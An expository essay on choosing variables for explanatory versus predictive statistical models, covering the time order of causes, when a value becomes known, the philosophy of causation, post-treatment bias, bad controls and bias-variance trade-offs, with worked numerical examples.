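# Choosing variables to explain and to predict: causes that come first and predictors known in time

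## Explanatory and predictive modelling

Researchers fit statistical models mainly to explain why an outcome occurs or to predict it in cases nobody has observed yet. The same data can serve both purposes, but the variables that belong in the model differ. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, illustrates the difference with wine. A model that explains the quality of a finished wine would include the characteristics of its barrel, since the barrel is one of the causes. A forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine has to leave the barrel out, even though it will matter as much to this wine as it did to earlier ones, because the wine has not gone into a barrel yet and the forecaster has no values to enter.

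Explanatory modelling uses a statistical model to test or estimate a causal claim about why an outcome occurs. Predictive modelling uses a model to produce values for new or future cases, and the modeller judges the model by its accuracy on cases not used to build it. Forecasting is predictive modelling in which the new cases lie in the future, although *Predictive economics* (2025) uses "forecasting" only for projections from a narrower family of time-series models. Shmueli also recognises descriptive modelling, which summarises the structure of a dataset compactly and aims neither to identify causes nor to predict new cases.

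### Regression in brief

Most of the examples below use regression, which expresses an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables plus a remainder:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

Here y is the outcome and the x's are the predictors, which are more often called explanatory variables in explanatory work. The β's are coefficients that the modeller estimates from data, and ε is the error term, the part of y that the x's do not account for.

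The textbook chapter *Linear regression models* gives an example with monthly sales as the outcome and total advertising spending as a predictor. If the estimated coefficient on advertising is 3, months with an extra pound of advertising tend to have three extra pounds of sales. Fitting the model doesn't show whether the advertising produced those extra sales. The firm may advertise most in December, when sales would have risen anyway. The coefficient may still work well for a forecaster who expects next December to follow the same pattern, but a manager may go badly wrong using it to estimate what doubling the budget would achieve.

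The manager's problem is endogeneity, a correlation between an explanatory variable and the error term that biases the estimated effect. Shmueli gives an example from health economics, in which a researcher tests whether health insurance affects demand for medical care by regressing the number of doctor consultations on insurance status. But health may influence both whether people buy insurance and how often they see a doctor, which would make it a confounder. If the researcher leaves health out, it ends up in the error term, which then correlates with insurance status, and the coefficient on insurance includes part of the effect of being ill.

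### Constructs, measurements and four contrasts

The hypothesis in that example concerned demand for medical care, but the data were counts of consultations. Shmueli traces the difference between explaining and predicting to this gap. Theories connect constructs, abstractions such as trust, poverty or well-being, while datasets contain measured variables that stand in for them, often imperfectly. In a causal theory, one construct produces another through some function F. The modeller has only the measurements X and Y, and fits a function f to them. In explanatory modelling, f has to match F closely enough that a finding about f is evidence for or against the theory. Predictive modelling does not need F, because the interest is in X and Y themselves and f is used to predict Y from X.

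Shmueli draws four contrasts between explanatory and predictive modelling, including the following three. In explanatory modelling, the function f represents a causal relationship, whereas in predictive modelling it need only capture the association between X and Y. Explanatory modellers construct f from theory so that they can interpret its coefficients, while predictive modellers often derive its form from the data and don't need an interpretation. Explanatory work is also retrospective, because it tests existing hypotheses, while predictive work is prospective, because it is meant to predict new observations.

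The contrast between bias and variance needs a formula. For a new case, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected squared error = Var(Y) + bias² + variance of the estimate

Var(Y) is the noise that would remain even if the model were correct and perfectly estimated. Bias comes from specifying the wrong model, and the variance of the estimate comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Explanatory modellers try above all to minimise bias, since a biased model misrepresents the theory. Predictive modellers minimise the sum of squared bias and estimation variance, so they sometimes accept a model they know to be wrong because its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

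Shmueli's later slides, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?*, add a fifth contrast. An explanatory model concerns the effect on an average unit in a population, while a predictive model has to produce a value for each unit. A trial can show that a drug works on average and still leave a doctor unsure how the next patient will respond.

### Two lists of criteria

These contrasts lead to different rules for choosing variables. For explanation, Shmueli's two main criteria are the construct's role in the causal theory and how well the variable measures the construct. The construct might be the supposed cause, or a confounder that the modeller has to hold constant. Its role also restricts its timing, because a cause has to happen before its effect (chronological precedence), and Shmueli admits only control variables that precede the causal variable.

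The criteria for choosing predictors are the strength of their association with the outcome, the quality of the data, and ex-ante availability, which means that their values are known when the modeller makes the prediction. A predictor does not have to cause the outcome. Data quality also has a different meaning in prediction, because a model needs the variables it was built on, in the same form, every time someone uses it, whereas two explanatory studies can measure poverty in different ways and still test the same theory.

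The slides annotate the same regression equation once for explanation and once for prediction. In the explanatory version, the modeller is interested in one coefficient and chooses the other variables to keep it free of bias. In the predictive version, the modeller wants to predict the value of y for a new case. The candidate variables are those that may correlate with y and will be available at the time of prediction, and the modeller keeps only those that improve accuracy on fresh data.

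Explanatory and predictive models sometimes exclude the same variable for unrelated reasons. Shmueli describes an explanatory study by Lucking-Reiley and colleagues of 461 coin auctions on eBay, which related the final price to features such as the opening bid, the length of the auction and the seller's ratings. The number of bidders very likely affects the price, but the researchers left it out because the bidders' own choices determine it, which makes it endogenous. Someone forecasting the price before the auction opens must also leave it out, but only because nobody has bid yet. Halfway through the auction, the forecaster knows the number of bidders so far, and it is a useful predictor. That number is still endogenous, so the researchers' reason for excluding it from the explanatory model still applies.

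Textbook notation can hide the requirement that predictors be known when the forecast is made. According to OTexts' *Regression models*, a set of slides on forecasting, predictors are "usually assumed to be known for all past and future times". *Linear regression models* suggests forecasting daily electricity demand from temperature and the day of the week. The assumption holds for the day of the week but not for temperature, and the equation does not show this difference.

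### Three dates

Every value has at least three dates: when the thing happened, when someone recorded it, and when the modeller could first see the record. Datasets often keep only one of them, so it is not always obvious when a value became known.

TDWI's *what is temporal data modeling* (2026) gives the example of a customer who files an insurance claim in January for an incident in November. Database specialists call November the incident's valid time and January its transaction time. If the insurer's analysts worked from a copy of the database taken at the end of each quarter, they would first see the claim at the end of March.

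Suppose the customer cancelled the policy in December, and an analyst wants to know whether the incident contributed. The incident can be a cause because it happened before the cancellation, even though it was recorded late. But a colleague forecasting on 1 December which customers would cancel could not have used it, because no record of it was available yet. Explanation depends on when an event happened, while prediction depends on when the modeller could first see it, which cannot be before it was recorded.

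In hospital records, a value can describe the patient at a time well before it becomes available, even when staff enter everything promptly. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, note that a positive microbiology result often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after a nurse draws the blood, though it describes the patient at the time of the draw. They also give the example of a nurse who enters a wound-care observation at 10:13 and records the time of observation as 8:20. A dataset that keeps only the 8:20 will make the observation look available almost two hours too early. The delay can be longer for procedure codes, which hospital staff sometimes add or revise during billing review after the patient has gone home.

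As a remedy, Albu and colleagues recommend using both dates in the same dataset. To date the onset of sepsis correctly, the researcher should use the time the blood sample was taken. When the same kind of laboratory result serves as a predictor, the researcher should use the time it appeared in the system.

An accurate timestamp can also mislead. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) studied an archive of forecasts of wind power, solar power and electricity demand in Great Britain. Each forecast is labelled with the time the underlying weather model started its run. Clients could not see the forecast until the model had finished and the vendor had processed its output, which typically took about 2.8 hours for the fastest weather models and 5.4 to 6.7 hours for those of the European weather centre, ECMWF. The values then kept changing for a while after publication. A researcher who treats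 the label as the time the forecast became available gives their own model information that no trader had at that time.

The wine forecaster's problem is simpler, because the event has not happened yet. In the hospital and the electricity market, the event has already happened or the computation has already begun, but the forecaster still cannot use the value.

### Where the distinction came from

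Philosophers of science once held that explanation and prediction were the same thing seen from different points in time. The classic statement is Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* treats an explanation as a deduction whose premises are general laws and statements of the conditions that held before or at the same time as the event, and whose conclusion describes the event. For instance, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury dips briefly and then climbs. The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. Deducing this movement from laws and conditions is an explanation if we already know that it happened, and a prediction if we do it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference "pragmatic", and held that an explanation is fully adequate only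 if its premises, "taken account of in time", could have served to predict the event. Philosophers later named this the symmetry thesis.

A forecaster needs premises that are known in time, but in a deduction a premise supports the conclusion just as well even if nobody could have known it beforehand. Given the right laws, facts about the barrel would help to entail the quality of the wine, but a forecaster in the vineyard would not yet know them.

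The philosophers who attacked the thesis mostly had other objections. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas describes how criticism grew in the late 1950s. Israel Scheffler argued that people can predict successfully without an adequate explanation. In Douglas's example, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain but a poor explanation of it. Others argued that people can explain what they could not have predicted. Norwood Russell Hanson held that quantum mechanics explains single events that, by its own logic, nobody could have predicted, and Michael Scriven held that evolutionary biology explains without predicting. By the late 1960s, most philosophers had abandoned the thesis.

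Hempel's claim was somewhat harder to refute than this suggests. Scriven also pointed out that cows lying down in a field may let us predict a storm without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* entry replies that Hempel's claim covered only predictions derived from laws, and a rule of thumb about cows is not a law. That reply is less effective against Sylvain Bromberger's example of a flagpole, whose height we can deduce from the length of its shadow. The deduction relies on laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height.

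In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) made the separation between explanation and prediction that matters most for statistics. They accepted that the two share a logical structure in the exact sciences but denied that they do in the inexact sciences, which they said include engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. They argued that these fields need methods designed specifically for prediction, such as the systematic use of expert judgement and simulation. Shmueli cites this work as a turning point and applies the separation to statistics, including the choice of individual variables.

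Applied researchers were slower to separate explanation from prediction. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading journals of information systems, the field that studies how organisations and people use computing. Only 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims, and just seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing.

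## Why a causal explanation needs the cause to come first

Philosophers defined causes as coming before their effects long before regression analysis existed. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as "an object, followed by another", where objects like the second always follow objects like the first. On this account, striking a match causes a flame because flames regularly follow the striking of matches. If Hume had required only that the two occur together, the flame could equally have counted as the cause of the striking.

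### Correlation has no direction

Few causes produce their effects every time. Many smokers never develop lung cancer, for instance, though smoking causes it. Several twentieth-century philosophers therefore replaced Hume's invariable succession with probability, and held that a cause C makes its effect E more likely:

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

Defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect allows for smokers who stay healthy, but it doesn't distinguish cause from effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out that if C raises the probability of E, then E also raises the probability of C. Both statements are equivalent to P(C and E) > P(C) × P(E), which stays the same if C and E are swapped. Correlation coefficients have the same symmetry.

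Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, uses old cholera figures that show why a causal explanation needs the cause to come first. Of 818 people, 279 were inoculated, and three of them caught cholera. Of the other 539, 66 caught it. So 98.9% of the inoculated escaped the disease, compared with 91.6% of the whole sample, and inoculation raised the probability of escaping. But escaping also raised the probability of inoculation, since 36.8% of those who escaped had been inoculated, compared with 34.1% of the whole sample. Nobody would conclude that escaping cholera caused the earlier inoculation. Suppes excludes that conclusion by definition, because he counts an event as a "prima facie cause" of another only if it occurs earlier and raises the other's probability.

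Some philosophers have tried to explain the direction of causation rather than stipulate that causes come first. Hans Reichenbach, whose definition of a cause also required it to come first, looked for the direction in a statistical asymmetry. When two events are correlated and neither causes the other, an earlier event often accounts for the correlation, while a later event seldom does. Nancy Cartwright proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every relevant background situation, and thought this made time order unnecessary. Wayne Davis and Ellery Eells replied that, under her account, effects still sometimes count as causes of their own causes. Researchers who now draw causal relations as diagrams of arrows often use time order, because if X concerns an earlier time than Y, they can rule out an arrow from Y to X before looking at any data.

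### The barometer and the storm

An event can come before another without causing it. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows soon after. The mercury falls before the storm, and a storm is more probable after such a fall, so the fall meets both of Suppes's conditions for a prima facie cause even though it does not cause the storm.

Suppose pressure drops on one day in five. Storms follow on 60% of those days and on 5% of the others. The barometer falls on 90% of the days when pressure drops and on 10% of the days when it doesn't, and its errors are unrelated to the weather. A storm then follows about 43% of the barometer's falls, but only about 6% of the days when it holds steady. Among days when pressure dropped, though, the chance of a storm is 60% whether or not the barometer fell. Reichenbach said that in such a case the pressure "screens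 off" the barometer from the storm. Suppes calls the barometer's fall a spurious cause, because earlier events account for all of its association with the storm.

The word "earlier" matters because a step between cause and effect can also screen off the cause. If smoking caused lung cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, the tar would screen off smoking from cancer just as pressure screens off the barometer. Among people with the same amount of tar, smokers would get cancer no more often than anyone else. We would still want to say that smoking caused the cancer, so Reichenbach and Suppes consider only events that happened no later than the supposed cause. Shmueli's rule that controls must precede the causal variable follows the same reasoning.

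The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* lists three requirements for a causal claim: the cause comes first, it is associated with the effect, and alternative explanations are ruled out. A barometer reading meets the first two as a cause of a storm but fails the third, because air pressure explains both. The reading could even pass a test of Granger causality, which checks whether one series' past values improve forecasts of another, if the forecaster had no other record of pressure.

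### Causes that act at once

Kant gave the example of a lead ball resting on a cushion. The ball causes the dent, but the ball's pressing and the dent exist at the same time.

Defenders of strict precedence reply that there is a small delay between cause and effect if we look closely enough. Huemer and Kovitz (2003), in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous*, describe this reply using the example of an engine pulling a railway wagon. The coupling stretches slightly before the wagon starts to move, so each stage of the engine's motion causes a slightly later stage of the wagon's. Relativity also seems to require some delay, since no influence can travel from the engine to the wagon faster than light.

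Huemer and Kovitz do not think the reply works, because the basic laws of classical physics contain no such delay. Newton's second law relates a body's acceleration at any moment to the force on it at that moment. When two balls collide and deform, their accelerations rise and fall with the force between them.

Hume argued against simultaneous causation. If any cause were simultaneous with its effect, he thought, all causes would have to be. Each effect causes something else, so the entire chain would happen at once, and the result would be "the utter annihilation of time". Hume Texts Online's *Overview of Treatise 1 3 1 10* calls the argument "rather weak". Huemer and Kovitz accept its logic on Hume's own picture of time, in which indivisible moments follow one another, but they reject that picture. If time is continuous, no moment has a next one, so there is always a gap between two different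 moments. A cause at the earlier moment would have to act across that gap, after it had ceased to exist. Hume himself ruled out action across a gap in time, and in continuous time this makes direct causes simultaneous with their effects. Causal processes can still take time. For example, a force acting for a second changes a body's velocity throughout that second.

Without time order, Huemer and Kovitz need another way to tell the cause from the effect. They observe that the arrangement of bodies in a physical system determines how each will accelerate, but different arrangements can produce the same acceleration. An object accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared may be falling off a roof, or sitting in a car whose driver is pressing the accelerator.

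Their argument seems worth accepting for direct causes, but statistical studies seldom concern those. Huemer and Kovitz themselves say that one ball's momentum before a collision affects the other's momentum afterwards only through the collision. Many more steps connect an insurance policy with a visit to the doctor, and those steps take time on either view. Suppes, in *Problems of causal analysis in the social sciences*, grants that simultaneous causation has some basis but sets it aside as a complication. Kant's cushion is a reason to weaken the rule slightly, requiring only that a cause not come after its effect.

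### Effects that come before their causes

Some philosophers would drop even the weaker rule. In 1954 Michael Dummett defended the idea that an effect could precede its cause, while Antony Flew thought it contradictory. Two years later Max Black published what philosophers now call the bilking argument. Suppose Houdini nearly always predicts a coin toss correctly, and someone suggests that the later toss causes the earlier prediction. Once Houdini has made his prediction, we can stop the toss or turn the coin to show the opposite face. The prediction has already happened, so Black concluded that the toss cannot be its cause.

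The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) entry sets out several replies. One is that preventing the toss on one occasion shows only that this toss, which never took place, did not cause this prediction. The toss might still be the cause on other occasions, when nobody interferes. Likewise, we can prevent an ordinary cause and still see the effect when something else brings it about. Another reply is that if the toss causes the prediction, attempts to prevent the toss after the prediction will always fail. That sounds odd for coins, but less so for physical processes beyond human control.

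Someone can defend backward causation without claiming that anyone can change the past. An ordinary cause helps make the future what it will be, but doesn't change it from what it was going to be. A backward cause would likewise help make the past what it was. The defender does have to hold that the future is as real as the present, since something that doesn't exist could hardly cause anything.

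These replies make it hard to maintain that backward causation is a contradiction, but they give little reason to look for it in economics or medicine. Physicists and philosophers sometimes invoke it to interpret quantum entanglement. In the applied sciences, however, the bilking test is easy to run, at least in thought, and later events fail it. For example, if a farmer throws away fertiliser after the harvest, the harvest does not become smaller.

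### Anticipation

Responses to expected events can seem like counterexamples, because they come before the events themselves. If customers know that a product will be cheaper next week, some of them wait, and sales fall today. *Causal models and predictors* also describes firms that stop building petrol stations because a law will ban sales of petrol cars in two years.

The usual reply is that the cause is the expectation, which people formed before they acted. Black's test supports this. If the shop cancels the promotion at the last minute, sales the week before are still low, because customers have already stayed away. If the shop runs a promotion without notice, sales the week before do not fall. So the promotion makes no difference to earlier sales once we hold the expectation fixed.

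Customers may delay buying when they expect a promotion, so an explanatory model should date the cause from the announcement, or from whenever customers worked out the pattern of past promotions. A researcher who compares sales during a promotion with sales the week before will exaggerate its effect, because some customers were already waiting for it. For a forecaster, a promotion already in the calendar is simply a useful predictor.

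### Reverse causation in a regression

Shmueli takes the health-insurance example from Rainer Winkelmann and describes its endogeneity as reverse causation, because the number of doctor consultations can determine insurance status.

A consultation next spring cannot make someone buy insurance this autumn. But people who expect many consultations have more reason to buy it, and they may expect them because they are ill. This is another case of anticipation, with health as the confounder. Causation can also run in reverse, from consultations to insurance. If a survey asks about consultations over the past year and about insurance today, some respondents may have bought their policies because of the consultations.

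A simple case shows how far this can mislead. Let Y be the number of consultations and X the amount of insurance cover, and suppose that cover has no effect on consultations at all. Instead, people choose cover according to the consultations they have already had, so that X = Y + V, where V is independent of Y and has the same variance. The coefficient from regressing Y on X is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(V)) = 1/2

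The researcher would estimate that each extra unit of cover adds half a consultation, when the true effect is zero. A bigger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

*Causal models and predictors* analyses a dataset in which monthly advertising and sales in the same month have a correlation of 0.87. Advertising may increase sales, but higher sales may also give the firm more to spend on advertising. Monthly totals do not show which came first within the month.

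Researchers often respond by measuring the supposed cause in an earlier period. In the insurance study, they could record who had a policy in January and count consultations from February onwards, so that those consultations could not have led to the January policies. But the data would still include people who bought policies because they expected to be ill, and to account for them the researchers would need a measure of health from before the purchase.

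### Controlling for something the treatment changed

That measure of health has to be taken before people buy insurance, because insurance may change their health. A variable that the supposed cause may have changed is called a post-treatment variable, and controlling for one can bias the results of even a randomised experiment.

Suppose researchers assign places on a training course at random. T is 1 for people who take the course and 0 for everyone else. U is motivation, which nobody observes and which is independent of T because of the random assignment. M is the score on a test after the course, and Y is later income, all in convenient units:

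M = T + U
Y = T + 2U

The course raises income by 1, so the true effect of T is 1. The test score has no effect on income. Four people are enough to show what happens:

| Person | T | U | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Cara and Dev, who took the course, have an average income of 4, while Ana and Ben average 3. The difference is 1, which is correct.

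Now suppose the researchers control for the test score. Since U = M − T, we can substitute for U in the equation for income:

Y = T + 2(M − T) = 2M − T

The regression of Y on T and M fits perfectly, and the coefficient on the course is −1. If this were the effect of the course, the course would make people poorer. In the table, Ben and Cara have the same score, but Cara needed the course to reach it and Ben did not, so Ben must be more motivated. His extra motivation adds 2 to his income, while the course adds only 1 to hers, so the coefficient is negative. Random assignment made motivation equal on average between the two groups, but comparing people with equal scores made it unequal.

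The same equation is ideal for prediction. Anyone who knows a new person's T and M in time can calculate Y without error, but without M they would have to guess U. The negative coefficient correctly adjusts the estimate of motivation drawn from the score. It does harm only if someone mistakes it for the effect of the course and closes the course down.

### How often researchers do this

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) examined all 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had conditioned on variables that the treatment might have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped or selected cases based on one, and eight did both. In nine of the 75 articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had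 changed a variable they conditioned on.

Dropping cases, which often means discarding participants who failed an attention check, can make the treatment groups less comparable. The people who fail after one version of the treatment may differ from those who fail after another, even if the failure rates are equal. The problem may be worse in observational studies. Montgomery and colleagues cite an estimate by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen that as many as four in five observational studies in top journals may condition on post-treatment variables.

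Montgomery and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 1,234 people recruited online in April 2017. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Participants rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. The sample leaned Democratic, and the extra sentence lowered support by 0.214 points.

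A reviewer might wonder whether participants were reacting to Trump or to what the sentence implied about Eid's politics. The obvious check is to control for the ideological distance between each participant and Eid. With that control, the estimate shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate became positive (+0.257) among participants who placed themselves close to Eid and was −0.460 among the rest.

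Participants had placed Eid on the ideological scale after reading the biography, and the sentence about Trump made her look more conservative. The people who felt ideologically close to her were therefore mostly conservatives in the group that saw the sentence and nearer the centre in the group that didn't. The positive estimate came from comparing these two sets of people, who would probably have viewed Eid differently anyway.

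An obvious precaution is to measure such variables before the treatment. But asking people about a subject beforehand may change how they react to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

### Bad controls that come first

Controlling only for variables that came before the treatment is a good rule of thumb, but Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing good controls. They instead draw the assumed causes as arrows and trace the routes by which the treatment and the outcome could be associated. Good controls block the routes that do not represent the treatment's effect and leave the others open.

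In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether one person's civic engagement (X) leads to another's in the next period (Y). Controlling for friendship (Z) can bias the estimate, even though the friendship existed before either. Suppose altruism makes each person more engaged and also makes them more likely to be friends. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two people's altruism, independent of each other, and for simplicity let X = U₁, Y = U₂ and closeness of friendship Z = U₁ + U₂. Neither person's engagement affects the other's, and a regression of Y on X alone correctly gives a coefficient of zero. If we add Z, then Y = Z − X, and the coefficient on X is −1. This is the same mistake as with the test score, although here the control came first.

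Controlling for an earlier variable can also magnify an existing bias. In the health insurance example, suppose that cover X depends on poor health U and a discount Z, with X = Z + U, and that consultations are Y = U. Z and U are independent and have equal variance. Insurance again has no effect on consultations, but regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of 1/2 because sick people buy more cover. Adding the discount to the regression gives Y = X − Z, which doubles the false effect to 1. This happens because the discount is unrelated to health, so controlling for it leaves only the variation in cover that comes from health.

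Controlling for some later variables does no harm. For example, insurers send paperwork to their customers. If the paperwork affects neither health nor consultations, controlling for it creates no bias, though it makes the estimate less precise. If paperwork and poor health both influence who answers the survey, controlling for the paperwork can even remove the selection bias that comes from analysing only the respondents.

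A researcher may also have good reason to control for a variable through which the treatment works, to isolate the remaining effect. This requires that no unobserved variable influence both the intermediate variable and the outcome. Otherwise the estimate can be misleading. For example, smokers' babies die more often than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight, smokers' babies die less often. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that this may be because low birth weight in a non-smoker's baby must have another cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be more dangerous than smoking.

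A causal diagram improves on time order only if the researcher draws the arrows correctly, and the data alone often can't show which diagram is right. If friendship in the earlier example also affected the second person's engagement directly, the estimate would be biased whether or not the researcher controlled for friendship, and they would need further assumptions to tell which bias was larger. Time order is still valuable because it rules out many wrong diagrams with little effort.

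### When the cause happened and when someone measured it

Researchers sometimes learn of a cause only after its effect, as with the insurance claim filed in January. A laboratory can read a patient's genotype years after the patient falls ill, and the genotype can still help explain the illness because the patient inherited it long before. For the same reason, the genotype can serve as a control.

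Measuring a variable late is safe only if neither the treatment nor the outcome could have changed its value in the meantime. An inherited genotype meets that condition, but many traits that seem fixed do not. Montgomery and colleagues note that treatments can affect even the racial or partisan identity that people report afterwards. Late measurement can also distort the sample, even when the values are accurate. If researchers can obtain blood only from patients who survived, a gene that makes the illness more deadly will be rarer in their sample than among everyone who had the illness.

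## Why a predictive model may omit causes and use variables that are not causes

A doctor looks at a patient's symptoms to judge whether the patient has a disease. Symptoms are effects of the disease, so they cannot explain why the patient has it, and controlling for them could badly distort a study of its causes. But they may be the best predictors the doctor has for the diagnosis.

The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome among cases with the same predictor values. That average depends only on how often each combination of predictor and outcome values occurs. If two different sets of causes produced the same frequencies, the same forecasts would be best for both.

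*Correlation, causation and forecasting*, part of a forecasting textbook, describes a model that predicts monthly drownings at a beach resort from ice-cream sales. Ice cream doesn't cause drownings, but people buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather, so the model can forecast reasonably well. *Causal models and predictors* makes the same point using the correlation of 0.62 between the number of storks and the birth rate across countries. Someone who had to estimate a country's birth rate and knew only how many storks it had should use that number.

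Both textbooks add that understanding the causes often leads to better predictors. Temperature and visitor numbers will probably predict drownings better than ice-cream sales do, and the size of a country will probably predict births better than its number of storks. Once the forecaster has the better variable, the old one may add nothing. But this depends on measuring the better variable well. If the nearest thermometer is fifty miles inland, ice-cream sales may still help the forecaster estimate how hot it was on the beach.

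### When leaving out a cause improves the forecast

Forecasters leave out some causes because they will not know the values in time, and others because the data would cost more than the improvement is worth. Sometimes the other predictors already supply the same information. Hot weather makes people buy ice cream, but *Causal models and predictors* points out that the weather and ice-cream demand follow the same seasons, so a model that includes the season may gain little from temperature.

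Leaving out a cause can improve a forecast, even when the cause's values are free and known in time. The omission adds bias, but it also reduces the variance of the estimate because the model has one fewer coefficient to fit.

Suppose the outcome really does depend on two variables, each with a mean of zero:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

The noise ε has variance σ², and the modeller has n observations. Averaged over the observed values of the predictors, each estimated coefficient adds σ²/n to the variance. If the modeller drops x₂, then x₁ can stand in for the part of x₂ that is correlated with it, so the bias comes only from the remainder. Writing r for the correlation between the two predictors, the three parts of the expected squared error are:

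| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | σ² | 0 | 2σ²/n |
| x₁ only | σ² | β₂² × Var(x₂) × (1 − r²) | σ²/n |

The smaller model predicts better when the variance it saves, σ²/n, is larger than the squared bias it adds. Shmueli gives the general condition in an appendix, taking it from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007). Dropping q predictors lowers the expected error when

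qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here X₂ contains the values of the dropped predictors and β₂ contains their true coefficients. Multiplying by I − H₁ removes the part that the retained predictors can reproduce. The right-hand side is therefore the signal available only from the dropped predictors, summed over all the observations.

Suppose the noise variance is 9, x₂ has a coefficient of 0.5 and a variance of 4, and its squared correlation with x₁ is 0.75. Then x₂ adds a signal of 0.5² × 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.25 per observation. Dropping x₂ improves prediction if 0.25n < 9, that is, if there are fewer than 36 observations.

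| Observations | Expected squared error with x₁ and x₂ | Expected squared error with x₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.90 | 9.70 |
| 36 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| 100 | 9.18 | 9.34 |

These differences are small compared with the noise, but they add up when a modeller chooses among dozens of weak predictors. The break-even point rises if the noise is greater, the coefficient is smaller, or the predictors are more closely correlated. With a squared correlation of 0.9, x₂ would improve the forecast only with more than 90 observations.

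The calculation assumes that the new cases have the same predictor values as the old ones. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) finds that allowing for new values generally favours simpler models. In this example, if both predictors are normally distributed and the new cases are fresh draws, the break-even point rises from 36 to 39.

At 36 observations, the standard error of the coefficient on x₂ is 0.5, the same as the coefficient itself. In roughly one sample in six, the estimate would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only because it was about twice the true value or more. This helps to explain Shmueli's remark that removing a variable with a small coefficient can improve predictions even when the coefficient is significant. The modeller can't apply the condition directly because the true coefficient is unknown. The usual solution is to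 compare the two models on fresh data. Another is to keep the variable but shrink its coefficient towards zero, as ridge regression does, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

Dropping x₂ is a more serious problem when the goal is explanation. If x₂ is a confounder and x₁ also has a variance of 4, omitting x₂ shifts the coefficient on x₁ by about 0.43, and more data will not correct it. The shift helps prediction because it lets x₁ stand in for x₂. Predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has the causes right.

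With enough data, any cause that adds signal will improve the forecast, so the argument for dropping causes applies mainly to small or noisy samples.

### Correlated predictors, interactions and missing data

Highly correlated predictors are a problem in explanatory work because analysts cannot separate their effects. *Correlation, causation and forecasting* gives the example of a company forecasting its 2012 sales from data for 2000 to 2011. A competitor entered the market in January 2008, just as the economy began to decline. If the model includes both the competitor's advertising and GDP, the company cannot tell how much each contributed to the fall in sales, but it can still forecast as long as the two keep moving together. It would have trouble predicting sales if the economy recovered and the competitor stayed.

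This is consistent with the advice to drop a predictor that is closely correlated with the others. A high correlation with x₁ reduces what x₂ can contribute, while x₂ adds the same σ²/n to the variance whatever the correlation, at least while new cases resemble the old ones.

Ignoring causes can increase a model's prediction error much more when the correlations among the predictors change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compared a model with causal constraints to one without them. The unconstrained model had lower error on data like those used to fit it, but higher error once those correlations changed.

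Predictive modellers can also use interactions more freely. An interaction term, usually the product of two variables, lets the effect of one depend on the other. Shmueli notes that an explanatory model with an interaction must also include each variable separately, whereas a predictive model need not. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units on an ordinary weekday, 110 on a weekend or on a weekday with a discount, and 120 on a weekend with a discount. Weekends and discounts each add 10, and there is no interaction. If all four kinds of day are equally common, a regression containing only the interaction term will predict 106.7 for the first three kinds and give the interaction a coefficient of 13.3. This explains sales incorrectly, but the predictions are within 6.7 units of the true averages, and the modeller has two fewer coefficients to estimate. With few observations and noisy sales,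 the simpler model might forecast better.

The fact that a value is missing can also help prediction. Shmueli gives the example of fraud detection, where missing entries in financial statements may be informative. A modeller can use this information by filling each gap with a constant and adding an indicator that equals 1 wherever a value was missing. This method is unsatisfactory for explanation because, if the incomplete variable is a confounder, everyone with a missing value gets the same constant and the model no longer adjusts for the real differences between them.

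The Netflix Prize showed that missing data can be useful for prediction and that plausible causes can be of limited use. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its users' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. An AT&T team that later became part of the winning group found it useful to know which films each user had chosen to rate, regardless of the ratings themselves.

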